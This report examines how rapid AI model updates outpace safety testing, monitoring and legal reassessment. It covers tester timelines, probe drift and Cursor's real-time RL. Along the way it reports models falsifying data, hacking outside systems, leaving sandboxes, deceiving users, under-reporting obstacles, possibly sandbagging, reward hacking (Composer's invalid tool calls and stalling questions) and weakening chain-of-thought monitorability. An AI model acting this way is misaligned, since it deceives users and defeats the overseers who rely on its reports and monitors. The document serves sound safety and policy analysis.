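Trials with human participants are the hardest to repeat. Someone who has solved a problem cannot attempt it afresh, so each new trial needs new people or new problems. In early 2025 METR studied experienced open-source developers working with and without AI tools, and found little or no gain in productivity. METR still used that result in November to judge the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although OpenAI had released o3 and GPT-5 in the meantime. A provider that updates its model every month could not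 finish such a trial on one version before releasing the next.

Interpretation can also take longer than the test. When Apollo's task gave Astra a chance to falsify data, it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo believed that with so much awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Another 10,000 runs would not have helped, because the 0.17% rate was already quite precise. Apollo needed a more convincing test, which someone would have to design.

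The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem. It built a new test for Astra around simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of the 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected Astra's behavior. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI described the work in the system card.

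### What the work costs

METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, the highest budget it had used. Tokens are the fragments of text that providers count to charge for use. If all 385 longer runs had used the full allowance, they would have used 12.3 billion tokens. At illustrative average prices of $1 and $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $12,000 and $62,000. METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. Capping attempts there would cut the maximum bill by 84%, at the risk of underestimating the model.

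These sums are small for a large company, but they grow quickly when testers want statistical precision. Detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 cases. If each case were an agent task with METR's full token allowance, testing one version would use 74 billion tokens and cost $74,000 at the lower price. A provider with weekly updates would pay $3.8 million a year to check a single behaviour. This helps to explain why agent tests usually have far fewer cases than tests with short questions.

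Some test material is expensive to buy. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, a news report from July 2026, Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which the model would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, Canal said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it, and each zero-day would lose much of its value once the flaw became public.

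No source gives the full price, including salaries, of re-evaluating a frontier model. The way outside testing is funded also hides part of the cost. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. The developer pays for the computing, so it decides how much testing an outsider can do.

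### How long outside testers have had

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models says that at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure but says only that it is often necessary, and only for substantially novel systems. Most documented testing periods are much shorter. The table draws on miclchen's list, with METR's dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The weekday figures are counted from published dates, or estimated where only the length of the testing period is public.

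| Model | Released | Outside tester | Documented time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | About 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | About 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 17 |
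| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Less than a week | At most 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | About 3 |

The evaluation of GPT-5 came closest to the European figure. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR's access lasted until the day before release, which is unclear, it had exactly 20 business days. Testing of Claude Opus 4.6 was the most compressed. AISI had three working days, and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January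 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before launch, and has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment of the model.

These figures leave out models whose testing periods weren't published, so they may not be typical of the industry. They also understate the total effort, since several outside groups often work in parallel and the developer runs its own tests for longer. But testers who get access seven days before a launch may get less than seven days of useful work, and the checkpoint they test may differ from the model customers get.

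Whether a week is enough depends mostly on whether the test already exists. METR already had a finished set of tasks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was a modest step from a model METR had already studied. Apollo would have had to design new experiments for Opus 4.6. So a short period may be adequate for a small update to a familiar model, but it is poorly suited to a model that recognises the existing tests.

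### The complaints of July 2026

Some testers told Axios that they now had days with a new model instead of weeks. The published testing periods partly support this. The two shortest in the table are from 2026, but METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024, so rushed testing was not new. Researchers also complained that computing costs were rising as tests became bigger, and that they often shared one access point with other testers and so soon reached the provider's traffic limit.

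A cap on tokens per minute can limit testing as much as the number of days. Suppose an access point accepts a million tokens a minute. Running METR's 385 long attempts at their full allowance would take about eight and a half days, which is more than most testers in the table had. If four teams shared the access point equally, each would need about 34 days to run the same attempts.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all arise because companies admit outside testers voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. METR's experience partly supports this. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information.

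For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, another version that OpenAI called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software. Even with this better access, its measurement of the time horizon depended heavily on how its staff handled the results. Chan attributes this to models' increasing tendency to cheat and to notice when someone is testing them.

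Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, argued for moving outside tests into the training period. He thought a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal testing, so public release was no longer the important barrier. That July, for example, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Another example followed on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

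OpenAI has moved some of its own checks earlier. Astra models now have to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, followed by a period of restricted use before wider internal access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also held back some large reinforcement learning runs and restarted one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. These measures are internal, but Hobbhahn wants outsiders involved.

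Earlier access would give outside testers time to build new experiments before the final version exists. They would still have to test that version, because a model keeps changing during training, and METR's experience with the November bug shows how quickly results from one checkpoint can become useless. Early access also conflicts with security, since OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts who can reach them. It would probably be most useful to develop tests during training and then repeat them on the release candidate.

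### How much of the time a model has a current test

Suppose that a full test takes E days, a new version ships every T days, and testing begins on the day of release. The result arrives after E days and applies until the next version replaces the tested one. The share of time during which the version in use has a finished test is

coverage = (T − E) / T

If T is less than or equal to E, coverage is zero, because each version disappears before its test is finished.

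| Length of test | Update every 60 days | Every 30 days | Every 14 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 53% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 days | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 days | 88% | 77% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 days | 95% | 90% | 79% | 57% |

The 28-day row corresponds to the European figure of 20 business days. Based on Segreto's averages, with a test of that length, coverage of Anthropic's flagship releases would have fallen from 76% at the company's 2024 pace to 3% at its 2026 pace. These figures overstate the problem if customers can stay on an older model, because that model's test results still apply to them.

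OpenAI published safety results for GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026, updated the model on 7 October, and on 17 November published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol. If the versions shipped on those days, a 28-day test of the first version, started at release, would have finished on 20 October, 13 days after the update. The same test of the October version would have finished on 4 November, so its results would have been available for 13 of the 41 days (32%) before GPT-6.2 Sol shipped.

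Testers can improve coverage by starting before release. With a head start of L days, the time without a result shrinks to E − L days. A week's head start on a 28-day test raises coverage for monthly updates from 7% to 30%, provided the tested version is the one released.

The formula also assumes that a result expires completely at the next update, but some conclusions last longer. METR estimated how far OpenAI's models could improve in the six months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and even its upper estimate was below the level it considered dangerous. That conclusion could hold through several updates as long as progress stayed on trend. A finding that the model refuses a certain kind of request has no such margin and may not hold after the next update.

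A provider can avoid releasing untested versions by testing each update before release. One team that needs 28 days per test can then test at most 13 updates a year. The number of teams needed is the test time divided by the time between updates (E / T), so weekly updates need four teams working in parallel. Updates every five hours, as at Cursor, would need 135 teams, which rules out a test of about four weeks at that pace.

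Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to hiring four teams. As an illustration, four teams of five people, at $300,000 per person, would cost $6 million a year. By comparison, OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Finding 20 people with the right skills is harder, especially for non-profits and government institutes that test models from several companies. Their work also comes in bursts because releases are unevenly spaced.

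Even with extra teams, every update, including safety fixes, reaches users four weeks after the developer finishes it. Parallel testing can also waste work. With weekly updates, three newer versions are already in testing when the oldest gets its result. If the oldest fails, any versions built on it may have the same fault.

### The update that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it said that it had shelved the release because of internal test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do without checking with the user.

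Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as improved in other ways, being more capable at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a job is finished. This persistence may be connected to the regression, since a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is also more likely to go past a limit. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the balance was hard to find. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression, so it evidently had not found it when it cancelled the release.

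OpenAI's tests had missed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. This time the tests measured it, and the company acted on the results before release. As in 2025, the public account comes almost entirely from OpenAI, but shelving a flagship model is expensive, so the decision is fairly good evidence that the company took the results seriously.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 had been planned for October, two and a half to seven weeks earlier. The failed tests account for only part of the delay. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had also paused training for its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

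The new version also showed problems in testing. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. OpenAI also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, and before release it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

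Outside testers disagreed about how much GPT-6.2 Astra had changed. On biology, OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline in some areas, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found mixed results. On cybersecurity, AISI placed the model at the frontier, while the testing company Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back, but this is unproven. OpenAI released the model with these disagreements unresolved, so it evidently accepts some regressions and some uncertainty when deciding on a release.

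## Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Release tests miss some faults, so providers also run automated monitors over the traffic and pass suspicious conversations to human reviewers. Developers build each monitor around particular versions of the model, so an update can disrupt it. The monitor's scores may shift, so that the old alarm threshold flags too many conversations or too few. The new model may write in a style missing from the monitor's training examples, or represent the same idea differently internally. Records of normal usage may come from a model that is no longer running.

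### What an update can break

Text classifiers are the easiest monitors to reuse after a model update. An input classifier scores the user's request, and updating the main model does not change that request's wording. The mix of requests may still change, for example if users give a more capable model longer tasks. Updates affect an output classifier more because it scores what the new model writes. When GPT-4 began wrapping its code in quotation marks in 2023, a classifier trained on its earlier answers would have had to score an unfamiliar format.

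Providers also update the classifiers. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) excluded successive versions of Llama Guard, an open text classifier, from their main comparisons because its categories of harm had changed. After such a change, a rise in flags may not reflect any change in the model.

A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A linear probe calculates

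score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, and w and b are numbers that the developer fits on labelled examples. The probe flags a request when the score reaches a threshold T. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already computes. But updating the model changes the h that a given request produces, while w, b and T stay the same.

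Some monitors are models that read the reasoning another model writes before it answers, looking for signs of deception or a plan to break a rule. An update can shorten this reasoning or let the model reason more without writing it down. The monitor still runs, but it has less evidence.

A usage baseline is a record of normal activity, such as how often the model refuses or how many files an agent deletes. Staff investigate departures from it, but after an update some departures are just the new model's normal behaviour. Usage also varies by hour and weekday, so a full weekly pattern takes seven days to collect, and a model that changes daily is replaced before then. The provider can instead keep the old version running for a random share of users and compare the two versions over the same hours.

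Human reviewers can adapt to a new version, though their written guidance may rely on examples from the old one. Their main limit is time. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, nearly all harmless, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Reviewers then receive 10,000 false alarms a day. If an update raises the rate to 0.3%, they receive 30,000.

Suppose also that the monitor correctly flags 500 harmful conversations a day, and that there are just enough reviewers to read all 10,500 flags. After the update, they can read about a third of the 30,500 flags. If they choose at random, they will find about 170 of the 500 harmful conversations. At one minute per flag and eight hours per shift, reading every flag would take 64 reviewers instead of 22.

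### How a small shift triples the false alarms

An alarm rate can triple after a small change in the scores. If the scores of harmless conversations follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate is

FPR = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, and a rate of 0.3% puts it 2.75 above. An update that raises every score by a third of a standard deviation therefore triples the false alarms.

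AUROC, the usual measure of a classifier's quality, is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If every score rises by the same amount, the order stays the same and so does AUROC. A provider that checks only AUROC will conclude that the monitor still works.

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens with real updates. They trained probes on open models with up to 9 billion parameters, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied each probe unchanged to the model's successor. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows six of the tests.

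| Update | False positives, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, instruct models | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last post-training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
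| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The ratios are averages over 1,000 ways of dividing the prompts. In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

The largest changes came when a base model became an assistant, which is a bigger step than most updates to a deployed product. Eight of the tests compared one tuned model with the next, and in six the rate stayed within a factor of two. Shire and Kim warn that their two groups of tests also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. But they describe a concurrent study that used a 5% target and also found that updating an already tuned model moved the threshold less than updating a base model.

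In all ten cases where false positives doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. That helps only if reviewers can read the extra flags. With the Llama 3 base models, false alarms rose by a factor of 3.2 and detections by a factor of 1.4, so a fixed team reading flags at random would find fewer than half as many harmful prompts as before. The last row of the table is more worrying because reviewers would see no sign of a problem. False alarms almost disappeared and the review queue would have shrunk, but the probe missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts.

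An average rate can also hide a change for particular users. XSTest is a set of test prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. After the Phi update, the probe flagged these questions 2.2 times as often, although its overall false-positive rate had barely changed.

Safety updates may disturb a safety monitor more than other updates do. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on safety datasets. After 100 training steps, the probes' false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.4 times its target with the general data and 10.5 times with one of the safety datasets. The study used one small model and one random seed, but the result suggests that providers should recheck probes after safety fixes too.

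### Resetting the threshold

Recalibration means choosing a new threshold, T, for the new version. The provider runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and sets T so that the intended share of the probe's scores falls above it. Nobody has to label new examples. When Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests in their first group.

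A lower target rate requires more prompts. With a set of 1,000 prompts, about ten fall above the threshold at a rate of 1%, but only about one does at 0.1%, which is too few to set a threshold reliably. At 0.1%, about 100,000 prompts would put 100 above the threshold, with a random error of roughly 10%. Running that many prompts is a small job for a service with 10 million conversations a day, even if it updates the model several times daily.

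The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic. In the concurrent study, resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the prompts came from the population originally used to validate it. A provider whose users have moved from short questions to long coding jobs needs newer prompts.

Resetting the threshold does not restore detection. In the worst Mistral case, the probe detected 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the update with the threshold reset, at about the same false-positive rate. The provider needs labelled harmful prompts as well as harmless ones to discover such a loss.

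Providers can also use the stored prompts to decide whether a monitor needs attention. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-positive rate from the mean and spread of the monitor's scores on harmless prompts, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this method flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC flagged only 2%. The method also wrongly flagged about 10% of the other cases. Measuring the overall similarity of the old and new models' activations could not replace this check. In the Llama 3 base models, similarity was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet false positives tripled.

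### Whether a probe still works on the next version

Recalibration works only if the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that it often does not after an update. Duan trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks and tested them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. The study counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

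Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, caused a large drop in probe performance in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning caused one in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. The frequency of large drops also varied by task, from 57% of tests of probes for personal information to 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that a model should refuse. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions had trained the models to handle personal information differently, which probably explains part of the 57%.

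*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation (here, fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model). AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set of prompts. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the size of the rotation did not predict any loss in AUROC.

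The XSTest comparison used only 450 prompts, so Tsatsos could not rule out losses of about 0.045 or slightly more. False alarms also rose. At the default threshold, the original models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

The two studies may disagree because their probes used activations from different layers and tokens. Duan tested six fixed layers and used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is preparing its answer. Tsatsos chose the best layer and averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026), which used texts of known authorship, found that probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they used activations from the text itself, but only partly when they used activations from where the model forms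 its answer. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference between Duan's and Tsatsos's results. If it does, a developer who expects frequent updates should place probes on the user's text where possible.

Even the failures Duan found were mostly repairable. When he trained new probes on 42 of the updated cases, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still there in a different form. He also tried a method that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and gave the translated activations to the original probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by his standard of recovering half the loss or reaching an AUROC of 0.70. Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false-positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5, so a provider that repairs a probe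 this way still has to reset its threshold.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports much worse results. In its simulations, shifting a model's internal representations by 2% of their length reduced the accuracy of toxicity classifiers to near chance, while their reported confidence stayed high. Real updates seem to do less damage. Distillation moved the activations in Tsatsos's study by at least 28% of their length, judging by the angles he reports, and his probes kept working, so the direction of a shift evidently matters more than its size.

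Interpretability researchers face the same question with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a large dictionary of features that people try to name. Tsatsos cites Kissane and colleagues, who found that a dictionary trained on the Mistral 7B base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model. He also cites Galichin and colleagues, who found that dictionaries trained on a base model reconstructed the chat model's activations 7% to 8% worse, and that the same features activated in different patterns.

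Researchers already rely on feature dictionaries trained on one version of a model to study later versions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on the GPT-4o base model, to later versions of that model. A feature that remains after an update may still need a new interpretation if it responds to different text.

### When the model writes less of its reasoning

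A model's reasoning is monitorable to the extent that a reader can tell from it when the model is misbehaving. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than its predecessor's. This update weakened the evidence available to a monitor, and changing the monitor's threshold or retraining it can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote down.

Outside researchers took up the problem within weeks. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a post by Neel Nanda titled *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought*. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a Fortune report in which safety experts warned that Astra's novel design could make future agents harder to monitor. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes dividing models into compartments as a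 remedy.

Reasoning that is harder to monitor also makes versions harder to compare. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of a model's 100 cases of misbehaviour. If the next version misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches only 60 cases, the new model looks safer. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks flagged Astra about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor relied on written reasoning, missed cases could explain part of the drop, though not for actions that leave a visible trace, such as deleting files. Testers can check by taking cases where the actions alone prove misbehaviour and measuring how many someone reading the reasoning would have caught.

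### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding model, Composer, shows how short the interval between updates can be. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method. Cursor trains the model with reinforcement learning (RL), and "real-time" means that the training signal comes from people using the product.

Each cycle starts with the version currently in use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with that version and converts users' responses into reward signals. Its training system uses these signals to adjust all the weights, which produces a new checkpoint. Cursor then runs automated tests, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions, and deploys the checkpoint if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, which allows up to about 1,750 versions a year.

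Updates are this fast because, in this kind of training, the feedback should come from the same version that the developer is adjusting. Older feedback describes what a different model did. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained this for an earlier Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new checkpoint of that model and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

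Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are plausible but modest, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error and does not specify whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

The post also describes two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better score without doing what its developers wanted. In one, the problem involved Composer's tool calls, which it uses to do things like open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, avoiding a penalty for the failure. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes. Cursor does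 not say in the post how staff discovered the problem.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues say they caught this "through monitoring" and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour. Without the change, they say, the editing rate would have dropped sharply. They include a chart of how often Composer made edits over time, a usage baseline that would show such a drop.

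Jain's simplified reward for the earlier model shows how such an incentive arises. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does better by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. Cursor wanted this, and the trained model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For Composer, holding back in a similar way was a fault, because a user who has asked for an edit usually wants one.

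All of this is Cursor's own account, and the checks it describes concern product quality. Cursor mentions no tests between checkpoints of harmful requests, insecure code or deception, though it may run such tests without publishing them. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, because people notice when the product fails them. That is reasonable for broken tool calls, but less convincing for a security flaw the user never sees or an answer that pleases the user and harms someone else.

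### Whether evaluations expire

In January 2026, two months before Cursor's post about Composer, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argued that continual learning would undermine safety testing. A test result for a frozen model stays valid until the next update, but if the weights keep changing during use, the result soon describes a model that no longer exists.

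The post illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that could change in several ways without an attack or a decision by the developer. It might pick up hacking techniques from legitimate conversations with security researchers. It might learn to refuse less often, because most users who object to a refusal have a good reason and are happier when the assistant complies. Or it might come to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere.

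Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn in *Position* that a continually learning model could accidentally unlearn its safety training. They suggest monitoring after deployment as a possible response, but say that much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

Composer fits the argument only in part. Its weights change because of what users do, but Cursor tests each checkpoint before deploying it and keeps it fixed while in use, so there is always a definite model to examine. Outside testers whose evaluations take four weeks could not keep pace, but automated tests that run within the update cycle can, though repeating them so often produces false alarms.

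The two reward hacks support the claim that learning from users can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody chose. They also show that a developer can notice and correct such changes, at least when they affect something the developer already measures. The Composer post gives no direct evidence about refusals. But people often dislike being refused, so a system that rewards fewer dissatisfied follow-ups creates the pressure that the Oxford post describes. Published refusal rates for a series of checkpoints would help show whether this pressure changes how often models refuse.

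The Oxford post also warns that constant testing could teach a model to pass tests. Cursor's published cycle takes its rewards from users and uses the tests only to decide whether to deploy, so the model does not train on the tests directly. But a company that screens hundreds of checkpoints with the same tests will still tend to keep those that happen to do well on them. Adding new test cases reduces this risk.

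The post acknowledges that continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models and is "pretty far" off. Cursor's Composer does not disprove this, because it is a specialised product that learns in batches. But the post's claim that deployed models do not learn from users was already too broad, because four months earlier Jain had described one that did.

The paper's proposed remedies include limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, logs of what the model learned, and separate components for safety and for learning. None is fully developed. The paper also suggests that interpretability tools might be able to check whether the features behind refusal survive each update. Research on probes gives this some support, because the relevant information usually survives fine-tuning. However, features can become active in different patterns, and an alarm rate can triple while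 the activations look almost the same. Such tools would need regular checks against the model's behavior.

### Tracing an incident to a version

After an incident, investigators need to know which system produced the output. Suppose a user reports damage two days after an agent deleted the wrong files. If the provider updates the model every five hours, it may have replaced the model nine times between the deletion and the report. If the current version behaves well on the same request, an update may have fixed the fault, or the fault may have been outside the model.

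A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay fixed, as Qiu (2026) points out in *Context Scaling*, a position paper on the information that AI systems receive while working. For example, a mistaken summary saved in a model's memory can cause errors in later sessions. Qiu recommends that providers keep versions of memories as well as checkpoints, and that incident records link a harmful decision to the retrieved passage, tool output, memory entry, policy change or model update that preceded it.

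With such a record, investigators can restore the original conditions and change one component at a time. They might rerun the request with the old weights but without the memory entry, then with the memory entry and newer weights. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, they would repeat each combination and compare how often the fault appears. Without a record, ten candidate checkpoints, three filter versions and two memory states give 60 possible combinations, and the right one may be impossible to recreate if the provider deleted an old checkpoint.

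Developers also need the record to choose the right repair. If a bad memory entry caused the deletion, restoring last week's weights will not help and may bring back faults that later updates had fixed. Qiu therefore recommends that rollbacks of memories and other outside information be auditable separately from rollbacks of checkpoints.

Investigators should also be able to see which version of the monitor was running, what score it gave, what threshold applied at the time, and whether a person reviewed the flag. A low score suggests the monitor missed the harm. A score just below an outdated threshold suggests the threshold needed recalibrating, and an unread flag suggests there were too few reviewers. Users seldom know even which snapshot of the model answered them, so the provider has to log all this with each output, where the law allows.

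## Which updates trigger new legal or company assessments

Few laws or company policies require a full safety assessment after every update. Most require the provider to reassess the model only when a specified condition, or trigger, is met. The trigger can be a calendar date, a measured change in the model or its training, or an event such as a release. Providers can avoid each kind of trigger in a different way, and some kinds become easier to avoid as updates become more frequent.

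### Dates, measurements and events

A calendar trigger requires a review at fixed intervals, whether or not the model has changed. As updates speed up, the number of reviews stays the same, but each has to cover more versions. A six-monthly review covers about six versions of a model with monthly updates, 26 with weekly updates and about 875 with updates every five hours. Splitting a large change into small ones doesn't help a provider avoid review, because the review date is fixed. But a provider could delay scrutiny of a risky change by almost six months by releasing it the day after a review, or avoid the next review by retiring the model before it falls due.

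A measured trigger applies when a quantity such as training compute, a test score or estimated risk reaches a set limit. This suits frequent updating, because trivial updates need little work and only large ones require a full assessment. But the result depends on which earlier version the provider uses for comparison. Suppose the trigger is a rise of 10 points on a test of hacking ability, and each monthly update adds 2 points. If the provider compares each version with the one before, it never reaches the trigger, although the score rises by 24 points in a year. If it uses the last fully assessed version instead, it must reassess after the fifth update and again after the tenth.

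An event trigger calls for a new assessment after a release, a new use for the model or a serious incident. If every release counts, the number of assessments grows with the number of releases. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as usually appropriate for an assessment, so twelve a year would take one team 240 working days, or almost a full year. This gives providers a reason to present a release as something smaller. If only new models count, a provider can split one large release into twelve updates of an old model without triggering an assessment.

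The date of a release can also be unclear. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that providers try new versions before the official launch in A/B tests on randomly chosen users, in private previews for selected customers and on public comparison sites. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If regulators read that exclusion strictly, an A/B test could trigger the full set of duties, but a loose reading could let a provider serve an unassessed version to many people and call it a test.

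### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

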